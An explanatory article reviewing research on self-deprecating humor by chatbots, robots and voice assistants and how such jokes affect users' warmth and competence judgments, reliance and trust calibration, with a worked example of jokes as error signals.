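# Self-deprecating humor by AI systems and its effect on how well users calibrate their trust

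## What self-deprecating humor is, and what it means to trust a machine the right amount

Self-deprecating humor, which some papers call self-mockery, means joking about one's own flaws, limits or mistakes. Chatbots, robots and voice assistants do it too, using jokes written by a designer or generated by a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to write more of it). Designers and researchers disagree about how these jokes affect users. Some say they make machines pleasant to deal with, and others say they remind people that machines make mistakes. Critics respond that the jokes lead users to forgive a machine that has done nothing to deserve it. The underlying issue is trust calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is.

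A traveler asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the assistant says it does. The traveler finds the museum's own page and writes back that it is closed on Mondays. The assistant replies: "You're right, it's closed on Mondays. I've read half the internet and apparently skipped the sign on the door."

That last sentence could change several things at once. The traveler may like the assistant more, and may forgive a mistake that would otherwise have annoyed them. They may also think it less able than before, or more able because the joke was decent. This judgment of an agent's ability, whatever its real ability, is usually called perceived competence. Their trust, the belief that the system will do what they need, may shift too. Then they ask when a nearby restaurant opens, and either check the answer or don't. Reliance is what a person does with the output, whether they accept,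 check or reject it, and it alone determines whether the traveler shows up when the restaurant is closed.

These effects don't always occur together. A traveler may be charmed by the system and still check its answer, or be irritated by it but skip the check because they are in a hurry. Most experiments on machine humor measure liking, satisfaction or forgiveness, and few measure reliance, so it matters which one a result concerns.

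### Jokes and their neighbors

The psychological vocabulary for all this comes from Rod Martin and colleagues, who published the Humor Styles Questionnaire in 2003. Heintz and Ruch (2015), in *An examination of the convergence between the conceptualization and the measurement*, retrace how they built it. Martin's team reviewed the research on humor and well-being and sorted the uses of humor by goal (to enhance oneself, or one's relationships) and by manner (benign, or at someone's expense). Crossing the two gives four styles:

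- Affiliative humor amuses others and eases relationships, at no cost to the speaker.
- Self-enhancing humor keeps a cheerful, confident view of oneself in the face of trouble.
- Aggressive humor raises the speaker by putting others down.
- Self-defeating humor puts the speaker down, excessively, to win approval.

Self-deprecating humor is not on the list. Martin's team classed it as affiliative if the speaker remains self-accepting, and Heintz and Ruch counted only one item on the affiliative scale that represents it.

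Observers have trouble telling self-deprecating humor from self-defeating humor. Brown, Findlay and Brinker (2019), in *Individual differences in the way observers perceive humour styles*, showed 204 people fifteen clips of stand-up comedians and asked them to name the style of each. In five clips the comedians joked against themselves, and no more than 55 percent of viewers agreed on a label for any of the five. Viewers also most often labeled the three clips meant to show self-enhancing humor as self-deprecating. However, they thought the comedians they saw as self-deprecating had higher self-esteem than the ones they saw as self-defeating, which is how the theory distinguishes the two styles. The viewers' answers about their own humor were less clear-cut. Those who laughed at themselves so as not to take themselves too seriously had slightly higher self-esteem, while those who told funny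 stories about themselves to be liked had lower self-esteem and tended strongly to use self-defeating humor as well.

A user reading a chatbot's reply can't guess at self-esteem from posture or tone of voice. For machines, the line therefore has to depend on the wording, on how heavy the self-criticism is and whether it invites reassurance.

Studies of machine humor need to be careful when they borrow these labels. Heintz and Ruch asked 340 people to fill in the questionnaire and to rate how well Martin's one-sentence definitions described them. The two measures shared 49 percent of their variance for self-defeating humor but only 2 percent for self-enhancing humor. An experiment that reports an effect of "self-enhancing" machine humor may therefore have tested almost any kind of cheerful remark, so the lines the machine spoke are better evidence of what was tested than the label is.

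Several things a machine can say about its own failings are not jokes at all. The museum case gives an example of each.

| Form | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Self-deprecating humor | "Closed Mondays. Half the internet read, one door sign missed." |
| Self-enhancing humor | "Closed Mondays, then. My record for Tuesday to Sunday remains flawless." |
| Self-defeating humor | "I'm the worst guide ever built. Keep me anyway? I'm even worse at zoos." |
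| Plain apology | "I'm sorry, I got that wrong. The museum is closed on Mondays." |
| Standard disclaimer | "AI-generated answers may contain errors." |
| Statement of uncertainty | "I think it opens on Mondays, but I haven't seen this month's hours." |
| Humorless self-abasement | "I have failed you. I don't deserve to answer questions." |

A disclaimer is the same for every answer, right or wrong, while a statement of uncertainty applies to a specific answer. Real replies mix these forms. The assistant in the opening example corrected itself before it joked, so a study that compared its reply with silence could not show whether the correction or the joke caused any effect.

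### When the joke comes, and what it is about

The timing of a self-deprecating joke matters for nearly every argument about it. A joke in a greeting ("Hello, I'm your guide, please lower your expectations") reaches the traveler before any answer and applies equally to all of them. A joke that comes with an answer can appear right next to the claim that needs checking. After an error, the traveler already knows that something went wrong, so a joke can only change how they react to the error and what they expect next time.

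Self-deprecating jokes also differ in their target. An assistant with no access to current opening hours might compare itself to a guidebook from a charity shop. That joke is about a real limit, so a traveler who gets it knows to check the hours. If the assistant instead blames a lack of coffee, the limit is invented, and the traveler learns nothing about where the next mistake will be. The assistant might also joke about being a machine ("not bad for a box of warm sand"). That is true enough, but it is just as true when the answer is right, so it doesn't help the traveler decide which answers to check.

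The same joke can move from one group to another. A joke about never having heard of this year's events describes a real limit in an assistant without web search. Once the developer adds web search, the limit is fictional, and a user who believes the joke will distrust the assistant on something it now does well.

### Warmth and competence

Arguments for and against these jokes draw on an older theory of how people judge each other. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that people who meet a stranger first judge whether the stranger means well (perceived warmth) and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions (perceived competence). Susan Fiske and colleagues popularized these two dimensions in 2002 with the stereotype content model, which places social groups along them.

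People apply the same judgments to machines, mostly without noticing. Researchers call this the Computers Are Social Actors paradigm. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that listeners apply gender stereotypes to a computer based on whether its voice is male or female, and that players in economic games behave generously toward computers.

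Researchers usually measure the two judgments with lists of adjectives. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do*, a 2021 study, participants rated warmth with words such as "friendly" and "sincere", and competence with words such as "capable", "skilful" and "confident". A robot that jokes about its own blunders could be rated less "confident", which would lower its perceived competence even if it did its job as well as before.

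A self-deprecating joke may make an AI seem warmer but less competent, so it matters which of the two affects trust more. Recent experiments disagree. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk with a chatbot whose instructions set its warmth and competence at one of three levels each. Going from the lowest competence to the highest raised rated trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no detectable effect on this.

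Samson and Zaleskiewicz found nearly the reverse. They gave 400 Americans ten tokens each and let them send any number to another player. The participants knew that the amount they sent would triple and that the other player could keep it all. They sent an average of 6.3 tokens to a warm AI player and 3.5 to a cold one. The gap was smaller for human players, at 6.3 tokens for a warm player and 4.9 for a cold one. Competence made a difference of less than one token.

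The word "warmth" hides much of the conflict. In the token game a warm player was a "partner" who wanted the best for the participant, and a cold one was an "opponent" who wanted the best for itself. That is information about whose side the machine is on. Kadambi and colleagues varied how friendly the chatbot sounded, and a joke is much closer to that. If their numbers carry over, a joke that added some friendliness and took away a similar amount of perceived competence would lower rated trust on balance. Neither experiment tested jokes, though, and neither measured whether people checked an answer. (Sending tokens is behavior, but it is a bet on another player's generosity.)

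There is less evidence about how warmth affects reliance itself. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed. In one study, warmth did not increase people's acceptance of chatbots, while in another, people put more trust in an extroverted AI financial advisor although its guidance was objectively worse. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the influence of warmth on reliance as indirect, making users somewhat more likely to accept the machine's answer when they are unsure. If that is right, a friendly manner has the most effect when users are least able to catch a mistake.

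### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account of how trust in machines should work is Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which draws on research into systems such as autopilots and factory controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior. Trust influences it through people's intentions, but it also depends on workload, time pressure, people's confidence in doing the job themselves, and the effort of using the machine. For example, a traveler who has little trust in an AI assistant may still follow its answer because the bus is leaving.

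People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See call the first error misuse and the second disuse. With a chatbot, the matching terms are overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct output.

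Trust that fits the machine protects against both, and Lee and See divide this fit into three parts. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is whether the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

A traveler's trust can match an assistant's overall accuracy and still be wrong for particular kinds of questions. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 95% of art history questions and 55% of questions about opening hours, and the traveler asks equally many of each. A traveler who expects 75% of answers to be right, whatever the subject, is correct on average but will believe too many opening hours and doubt too much art history. Trust calibration in the broad sense covers both the average and the individual case, and a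 joke can help with the individual case only if it comes more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Two findings in Lee and See's review are relevant to jokes about a machine's real limits. People keep relying on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand, and a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large, consistent one. Knowing where a machine fails seems to let people work around the failure and keep using the rest of the machine.

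Other parts of the review are less encouraging for designers who want to use humor. Trust is partly a feeling, and in Lee and See's model, feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. Features unrelated to capability can also affect trust. For example, a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Lee and See warn that a conversational machine may lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and so form false expectations. Their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

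The model was meant for machines that did not chat. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that it needs extending to systems that build rapport and negotiate, though they keep its idea of calibration. They also write that people who have not yet seen a machine at work commonly assume it is perfect. Once it errs, people tend to permanently lose that blind faith, although better performance can restore some trust. On this account, users expect too much when a system jokes in its greeting, but if it jokes after its first error, their expectations have just dropped, possibly too far.

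### What people go on when they trust a chatbot

Chatbots make calibration harder because their answers look much the same whether they are right or wrong. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, argue that users trust chatbots because they are fluent, confident and fast, and take politeness and responsiveness as signs of competence. The system that wrote the answer also produces these cues, so none of them is independent evidence that the answer is correct. The same is true of jokes. The model that got the museum's hours wrong also wrote the joke about the door sign, and a funny joke is no evidence that the model is right about the restaurant.

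Jaidka and Cai define trust as a willingness to accept and act on output without checking it, which is closer to reliance than Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. They still distinguish trust from reliance, with good reason, because some people use AI without trusting it. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Users also do little checking to make up for this lack of trust. When researchers tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, those who came across an AI-generated search summary clicked one of its sources in 1 percent of visits.

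Jaidka and Cai argue that miscalibrated trust is more a design problem than a failing of users. Whether people check an answer depends on their ability to verify it and their motivation to do so. An expert in a rush has the ability but lacks the motivation, while a worried novice is motivated but unable. Source links and statements of uncertainty help people who already want to check. For everyone else, Jaidka and Cai propose prompts to evaluate the answer during the conversation, such as a short delay before a high-stakes answer or a question about how confident users are before they copy the text.

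According to research, first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") reduce overreliance more than generic disclaimers do, though too much hedging makes a system seem less competent. A joke about a real limit, told along with the answer, partly resembles a first-person hedge, but studies would need to test whether users take it as a warning or merely as a joke.

One of the older results in their review is a reason not to judge such designs by how much people enjoy them. Making users commit to their own answer before they see the machine's reduces overreliance more than explanations do, but it also lowers their satisfaction. A developer who tuned an assistant on satisfaction scores alone would remove that step.

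## The view that self-mockery makes a machine easier to deal with, and what it costs in perceived competence

Designers who favor self-mockery usually start from the problem that annoyed users give up, and even an accurate machine can't help them once they do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Self-Mockery to Improve Task-Oriented Chatbot's Social Intelligence*, describe customer-service chatbots that often misunderstand what people type. Some frustrated customers insult the chatbot or leave before it has solved their problem. Liu and colleagues propose that jokes at the chatbot's own expense could keep more of them in the conversation.

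The idea that self-mockery makes a machine easier to deal with comes from research on how people joke with each other. Someone who jokes about a weakness gives up a little status, so the listener no longer has to deal with a superior. The linguist Michael Haugh describes the result as a sense of "shared ordinariness" that helps strangers talk. Self-mockery also lets speakers respond to other people's high expectations without losing dignity. Listeners may feel more capable next to someone who admits a weakness, which makes them more inclined to help.

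In the museum example, the traveler has just caught the assistant in a mistake, which is slightly awkward even with a machine. A correction alone wouldn't ease the awkwardness, but by joking about the door sign, the assistant acknowledges the mistake and lightens the mood. The joke takes only a second to read, and the traveler gets the right opening hours either way. The designers' case is strongest when, as here, the joke is added to a correction rather than replacing it.

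People who laugh at themselves may not look less competent for it. Neuroscience News summarizes research in which observers rated people who joked about a minor blunder as warmer and more competent than people who dwelt on their embarrassment, which observers often found excessive. The benefit disappeared when the mistake hurt someone or damaged their property. A chatbot has less to gain from joking, because its usual alternative is a plain correction rather than a show of embarrassment.

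A joke might also ease frustration by making the machine seem more human. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, argue that a small error seems more normal when a humanlike chatbot makes it, because people expect humans to make mistakes. Users who see an error as normal put less effort into explaining it and react less negatively. Two experiments generally supported this account and found that the benefit was in user satisfaction. The same process could harm trust calibration, since users who don't wonder why the assistant made a mistake won't know which other answers to check.

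### The pratfall effect

Designers often cite an experiment on clumsiness, *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, Willerman and Floyd, 1966). Male students at the University of Minnesota listened to tapes of an actor posing as a candidate for College Bowl, a quiz show for university teams. The candidate answered difficult questions, getting nearly all of them right in one version and fewer than a third in another. On some tapes he then spilled coffee over himself. The spill made the strong candidate more likable and the weak candidate less likable.

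The usual explanation is that a very able person can seem remote, and a blunder makes them seem more approachable. A mediocre person doesn't seem remote to begin with, so the same blunder only adds to their flaws.

The coffee-spill experiment is weak evidence about a chatbot's jokes, because it tested a blunder and the candidate didn't joke about it. The spill also had nothing to do with the quiz, so it gave listeners no reason to doubt his answers. When an assistant gives a traveler the wrong hours for a museum, it fails at the task the traveler is using it for, which is closer to missing an easy quiz question than to spilling coffee.

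Nicole Mirnig and her colleagues at the University of Salzburg asked 45 people to answer a small humanoid robot's questions and follow its instructions for building with Lego. The robot made eight errors with 21 of them, including repeating one sentence six times and telling people to throw blocks on the floor. According to the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), participants liked the faulty robot significantly more than the flawless one and did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in rated intelligence.

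Marco Ragni and colleagues tested a robot that made mistakes in its task. According to *Understandable Robots* (2022), people judged it less competent, less intelligent and less reliable than a robot that made no errors. The robot didn't joke about its mistakes, but the result is consistent with the coffee spill example: a mistake that has little to do with a machine's job can be endearing, while one in the job makes people think less of its ability.

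Whether a machine resembles the strong candidate or the weak one depends on what the user has seen it do. Newcomers expect perfection, according to Lucas and colleagues, so to them an assistant making its first error resembles a strong candidate who slips. After five errors in ten minutes it resembles a weak candidate, and the joke that was charming the first time may have become irritating.

People apparently find a chatbot colder when it can't do its job. Kadambi and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately and measured how warm people thought it was. Raising its competence from the lowest level to the middle one increased perceived warmth by 1.1 points, and raising it further had no detectable effect. By comparison, raising its warmth from the lowest level to the highest added 2.8 points. A joke that draws attention to poor performance could therefore undo some of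 the warmth it was supposed to create.

### A shopping chatbot that blames its eyesight

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the designers' case. To find suitable jokes for it, two researchers first read 2,950 one-liners from Reddit, and they found only 33 that a chatbot could use. Jokes from blogs brought the total to 140. Most of the self-deprecating jokes they found mocked human traits such as laziness or body shape, and some came close to harassment.

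So they wrote templates instead, on the theory that a machine can be funny about the ways it differs from a person. Each joke draws on four components:

1. a detail of the task, such as the color of a shirt
2. the human faculty that would deal with it, such as eyesight
3. the machine part that does the same job, such as a color sensor
4. a remedy for either one, such as glasses or a sensor upgrade

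A writer fits these components into a sentence and smooths the result. When the chatbot showed a shirt in the wrong color, it apologized for its poor color vision and added, "I think it's time to get a pair of new glasses". The humor comes from the mismatch between the machine and the human remedy. The chatbot had no eyes or color sensor, and critics say such jokes misstate the cause of an error. Greetings used fewer components. In one, the chatbot introduced itself as a shopping guide that had no body to put clothes on but still knew what would suit the customer. It also had jokes for customers who insulted it or stopped replying, including a complaint that it had worked so long it was running a fever.

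Liu and colleagues recruited 28 people, with an average age of 21, through a local university. Each participant saw a photograph of a dress shirt or a pair of sneakers and asked the chatbot to find it. The virtual warehouse held 16 versions of each product, which differed in features such as color and sleeve length. The researchers programmed the chatbot to correct only one wrong feature per reply, so it usually failed several times before showing the right item. After a failure, shoppers could press a button that sent the message "Stupid chatbot!", and after the third they could ask for a human. Everyone shopped once with the self-mocking chatbot and once with a plain one, and the researchers balanced the order.

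| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain chatbot | Self-mocking chatbot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.08 | 5.54 | Yes |
| Willingness to use it again | 3.96 | 5.92 | Yes |
| Funniness | 3.00 | 4.46 | Yes |
| Appropriateness of its language | 5.33 | 5.00 | No |
| Damage control (handling conflict and failure) | 4.13 | 5.29 | Yes |
| Emotional intelligence | 3.42 | 5.38 | Yes |
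| Thoroughness (precise, consistent language) | 5.38 | 5.42 | No |
| Manners | 5.00 | 4.88 | No |
| Moral agency (a sense of right and wrong) | 4.83 | 4.79 | No |

The last five rows are traits that Liu and colleagues group under "social intelligence", and the jokes improved two of them. The gains are large, and the difference in satisfaction is about as big as the typical spread of opinion among participants.

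In interviews, 19 of the 28 participants said self-mockery improved the experience. Some said it made them less angry about mistakes, and one said customers would find it harder to complain "to a smiling face". Critics of these jokes would object to them for that very reason. Other participants had reservations. One warned that a chatbot that joked too often would seem "glib", and another found the jokes unprofessional because they suggested the chatbot wasn't taking the task seriously. A third said the jokes calmed him down when he had insulted the chatbot, but didn't help at all when it got the product wrong, because he only wanted the right one.

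The ratings showed a similar tendency, though the differences fell just short of statistical significance. Participants rated self-mockery as most helpful for damage control when the chatbot was answering insults or silence (5.62), less helpful when it had made an error (5.19), and least helpful in a greeting (4.85). People who generally prefer humanlike chatbots tended to find the jokes more helpful at every stage.

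The main problem with the experiment is that the plain chatbot was very terse. It greeted shoppers with a single line, and after an error it wrote only "Sorry for the wrong color". The self-mocking version told customers it was nice to meet them, wrote longer replies and mentioned what it would do to improve. Any of these could have raised satisfaction without a joke. The jokes scored 4.46 for funniness, barely above the middle of the scale, while the largest gains were in willingness to use the chatbot again and in emotional intelligence. Part of the benefit may have come from ordinary friendliness. A fairer comparison would have used a plain chatbot that wrote equally long and friendly replies.

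The sample also limits the result. Liu and colleagues point out that older users care more about a chatbot's efficiency than its social skills. Nobody used either version for more than one shopping trip, and users may tire of a joke about eyesight if they hear it repeatedly.

A more basic limitation for trust calibration is that the experiment could not have measured overreliance. Participants knew from the photograph exactly what they were looking for, so they could see every mistake at once and had no reason to accept a wrong item. The experiment measured satisfaction and the intention to return, but not how competent the chatbot seemed. The closest measure was thoroughness, which concerns the chatbot's language and hardly changed.

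### Robots with a sense of humor

The scores in *Robot Humor* (Mirnig, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) do not show that people like self-mockery more than gloating, although Liu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that they do. In it, 22 people watched a short scene between NAO, a walking humanoid robot, and iCat, a stationary robot that can make facial expressions. NAO called iCat a "rusty bucket", turned its back, walked a few steps and fell over. Depending on the version, NAO laughed at itself, iCat laughed at NAO, both laughed, or neither did.

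On a five-point scale of likability, the robot NAO scored 2.00 when nobody laughed and 2.26 when it laughed at itself, a difference that was not statistically significant. iCat scored far higher in every version, including the one where it alone laughed at NAO's fall (3.90, against 2.11 for NAO). Yet according to the paper's abstract, people preferred the robot with the positive kind of humor to its gloating partner. The gap between the robots did narrow, from 2.07 points when neither laughed to 1.29 when both did, and more than half of that change came from iCat becoming less likable.

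The scene was a hard test because NAO had just insulted another robot, which gave people good reason to dislike it. Laughing at itself did little to make it more likable. The experiment measured only likability, and NAO laughed without speaking, so the result may be weak evidence about chatbots that make jokes.

Johanson, Lim and colleagues give the designers better evidence in *Amusing Androids* (2020). They had 91 people at the University of Auckland talk with EveR-4, a lifelike android playing a nurse. All the participants first asked it about the medical practice where it supposedly worked, and then rated it. In a second scripted conversation, they asked about influenza and how to book a vaccination. For about half of them, the android's lines now included three humorous comments. In one, it said, "I caught a computer virus once and it was terrible", and blamed its own use of a strange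 flash drive.

The researchers compared the two groups' ratings after the second conversation, adjusting for each person's first ratings. The joking android was rated more likable, with humor accounting for 8 percent of the remaining variation in likability, 6 percent in perceived empathy and 31 percent in how sociable the android seemed. Humor accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in perceived intelligence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' ratings of how human the android seemed were practically identical, which counts against the idea that jokes ease frustration mainly by making a machine seem more like a person.

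However, nothing went wrong in these conversations. The android gave correct information about flu vaccines, and it joked about being careless with a flash drive on another occasion. Like the coffee spill, this flaw was unrelated to the job. The experiment did not measure whether people trusted the vaccine advice or acted on it.

Researchers have also tested whether self-directed jokes are the funniest kind. In *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability*, Velentza and Bosser (2026) had a robot tell eight jokes to a class of 16 engineering students in France. The researchers chose the jokes, two for each of four humor styles, from a larger set written by GPT-4. Students found the self-defeating jokes funny 39 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for affiliative, 52 percent for self-enhancing and 61 percent for aggressive jokes.

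Velentza and Bosser's study is weak evidence about machines that joke about themselves. Its jokes were about classmates and French politics, and two jokes can't represent a whole style of humor. The students also knew each other well, and teasing is funnier among friends. Velentza and Bosser cite an experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper in which self-defeating humor improved people's ratings of the jokes. Their own study measured funniness and appropriateness, but not perceived competence or trust.

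### What the jokes cost

People can enjoy a machine's humor and still consider it a worse partner. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Philipp Kulms and others in which a humorous virtual agent made the interaction more enjoyable and improved rapport, but participants rated it as less cooperative than a neutral agent. Kulms and his team suspected that the agent didn't seem to be taking the task seriously, which was also one Hong Kong shopper's complaint.

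The effect may be stronger when people want facts. In *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy*, Jonas and Taddicken asked 36 people in Germany to watch a nine-and-a-half-minute video of someone questioning a voice AI about nutritional supplements. As they watched, they rated how trustworthy the AI seemed on a slider from 0 to 100. The average was 66. Ratings fell sharply at every humorous remark, to between 33 and 39, then quickly recovered. Most of the high points came when the AI gave its sources, drew distinctions or warned about the risks of supplements.

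The jokes were not specifically self-deprecating, and the ratings recovered within the same video. Viewers may also have moved the slider partly out of surprise, since some participants said in interviews that they hadn't expected humor from an AI at all. In a second study with 503 people online, Jonas and Taddicken found two groups of viewers who were largely unaffected by humor and empathy and two groups who were skeptical of the jokes. Both studies concern rated trust, and neither shows whether anyone would have checked the AI's claims about supplements.

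The most pointed challenge to self-deprecation comes from *Self-enhancing or self-deprecating* (2025), which reports three scenario-based experiments on hotel and hospitality robots with faults such as slow responses. Customers were more willing to keep using a robot that made self-enhancing jokes than one that made self-deprecating jokes. As a hypothetical example, a slow delivery robot could compare itself to a snail with a suitcase or say that great performers always arrive late. The first joke repeats the customer's complaint, while the second makes light of the delay without belittling the robot.

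In these hotel scenarios, the self-enhancing robot had the advantage because customers thought it had more expertise, which is close to perceived competence, and found it more playful. Critics of self-deprecation would expect the expertise result. The playfulness result is more damaging to the designers, because it suggests that a robot that loses perceived competence through self-deprecation does not automatically gain charm.

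The difference was greatest in luxury hotels and in standardized services, where every guest gets much the same thing. This is probably because guests who pay for polished service, or who want a routine job done properly, don't want a robot that draws attention to its faults. But the study again measured an intention, to continue using the robot, which people formed by judging a scenario. And since "self-enhancing" is a loose label, the finding may be about cheerful jokes that don't mention the fault.

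Liu and colleagues' result can still be right. Their chatbot's jokes did better than a curt apology, while the hotel robots' self-deprecating jokes did worse than cheerful ones. Both findings would be true if people prefer almost any friendly humor to a bare "sorry" but prefer some kinds of humor to others.

### When the joke adds warmth and when it costs competence

A self-deprecating joke seems most likely to add warmth when the alternative is curt and the mood is already tense. A customer who has just typed an insult gets more from a good-natured reply than from "That's not nice." A traveler who asks an already friendly assistant a calm question has much less to gain from a joke. Appearance may also matter, since Zhang, Gursoy and colleagues found that a service robot's sense of humor had less effect on customers' appraisals when the robot looked like a machine.

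Whether the joke makes the machine seem less competent probably depends on what it is about. Suppose the museum assistant jokes that it has never had sore feet from walking around a gallery. The traveler has no reason to doubt its advice, because giving advice doesn't require walking. If it jokes that it can't read a calendar, the traveler may doubt what it says about opening hours. The android's flash drive is similarly irrelevant to its task, while the hotel robot's speed matters to its job. None of these experiments varied only the target of the joke, so this is an inference from their combined results.

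High stakes should make the problem worse. One of Liu and colleagues' participants said he would be uncomfortable if a banking chatbot joked about itself while discussing his investments, because he would think the bank wasn't taking his money seriously. He thought a joke in the greeting would probably be fine. Liu and colleagues have similar doubts about humor in chatbots that give medical advice, because it could damage patients' trust.

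Designers also can't infer from a gain in warmth how users will behave. In a trivia experiment described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, people who rated an AI agent as more humanlike were less likely to change their answers after seeing the agent's. An assistant could therefore become more likable without becoming more persuasive, and designers would not see this in satisfaction scores.

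A loss of perceived competence can also help the user. If the assistant often gets opening hours wrong, the traveler should trust it less on them, and a joke that has this effect improves the traveler's calibration. If it rarely gets them wrong, the same joke pushes the traveler toward underreliance. A designer who only wants a pleasant conversation could avoid that risk by having the assistant joke about something else. The better reason to joke about a machine's own limits is to inform the user of real limits they need to know about.

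## The view that joking about limits warns users when to be careful

Some designers care less about whether users like a self-deprecating joke than about whether it makes them more careful. They start from evidence that people trust fluent machines too much. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify*, people who mainly used a chatbot to find information felt more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them said its answers "sounded reasonable". Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 American adults a system's answers to questions about health, travel, cooking and careers. People who also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud rated them as more accurate, although the content was the same.

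Developers usually warn users with a disclaimer, which has little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of whether people notice an AI's false answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

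Users may even find a disclaimer reassuring. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small student survey by Todkar (2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The survey's numbers are less useful because, on a five-point scale, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.26 when it appeared in a banner and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

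A joke at least looks different from the gray disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. Blanchard and colleagues note that people in the middle of a task rarely stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them, and a joke about the sign on the museum door could be that prompt. The traveler may also remember the joke the next time they ask about opening hours. This is a plausible guess, but someone could remember the joke and still forget to check the hours.

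### What has to be true for the warning to work

The joke has to name a real limit, preferably a specific one. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, they became better at catching its errors and at relying on it when they should. A joke about misreading holiday timetables could have some of the same effect.

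The system also needs a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, so that it can joke about those. The model's own confidence can be a poor guide. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to say how sure they were as they answered exam questions. Answers given with strong certainty were wrong about 15 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 49 percent of the time for the smallest model. These models date from 2024, but a developer using a newer one would still have to measure how well its stated confidence predicts its errors before using that confidence to decide when to joke.

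Finally, the user has to take the joke as information about the assistant's limits. If the assistant jokes about everything, the user will reasonably conclude that joking is just how it talks.

### What a user can learn from a joke in 100 answers

Suppose the museum assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. It jokes about its limits in half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones.

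| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a joke | 8 | 10 | about 56% |
| Without a joke | 72 | 10 | about 12% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 20% |

An answer with a joke therefore has about a 56 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 20 percent for all answers and about 12 percent for answers without a joke. The strength of the signal depends on the ratio between the two joking rates. Here wrong answers are five times as likely as right ones to include a joke, so a joke multiplies the odds of an error by five, from 1:4 (20 wrong answers and 80 right ones) to 5:4 (10 wrong and 8 right). If the assistant joked equally often in right and wrong answers, the ratio would be one, and the jokes would not help the traveler decide which answers to doubt.

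Whether this helps depends on what the traveler does next. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as good decisions.

| What the traveler does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects only the answers with jokes | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Accepts a random 80 percent | 64 | 4 | 68 |

A general joke in the greeting could produce the result in the last row. The traveler concludes that the assistant is wrong about a fifth of the time, and doubts a fifth of its answers without knowing which ones are wrong. On average, the traveler's trust matches the assistant's accuracy exactly, because the assistant is right 80 percent of the time and the traveler accepts 80 percent of its answers. But the traveler makes 12 fewer good decisions than someone who believes everything.

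Average calibration and case-by-case calibration need separate measures. *What large language models know and what people think they know* uses two. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A joke in a greeting could narrow the calibration gap but not the discrimination gap.

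Even the well-placed jokes in the example gain the traveler only two good decisions, and that gain is easily lost. If the assistant also joked in a fifth of its right answers, a traveler who rejected every answer with a joke would reject 16 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, and the number of good decisions would fall to 74. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, rejecting such an answer helps only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. If believing a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, because it means a wasted trip across town, rejecting helps once the chance of an error passes 25 percent.

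Checking an answer that comes with a joke is usually better than rejecting it. If the museum's own page always settles the matter, a traveler who checks the 18 answers with jokes catches 10 errors and ends up with 90 correct answers. Checking 18 answers at random would catch three or four errors, and catching 10 that way would take about 50 checks. The best argument for the joke as a signal is that it saves effort even when it is too imprecise to justify rejecting an answer. However, another 10 errors come without a joke, and a traveler who assumes that answers without jokes are correct will miss them all.

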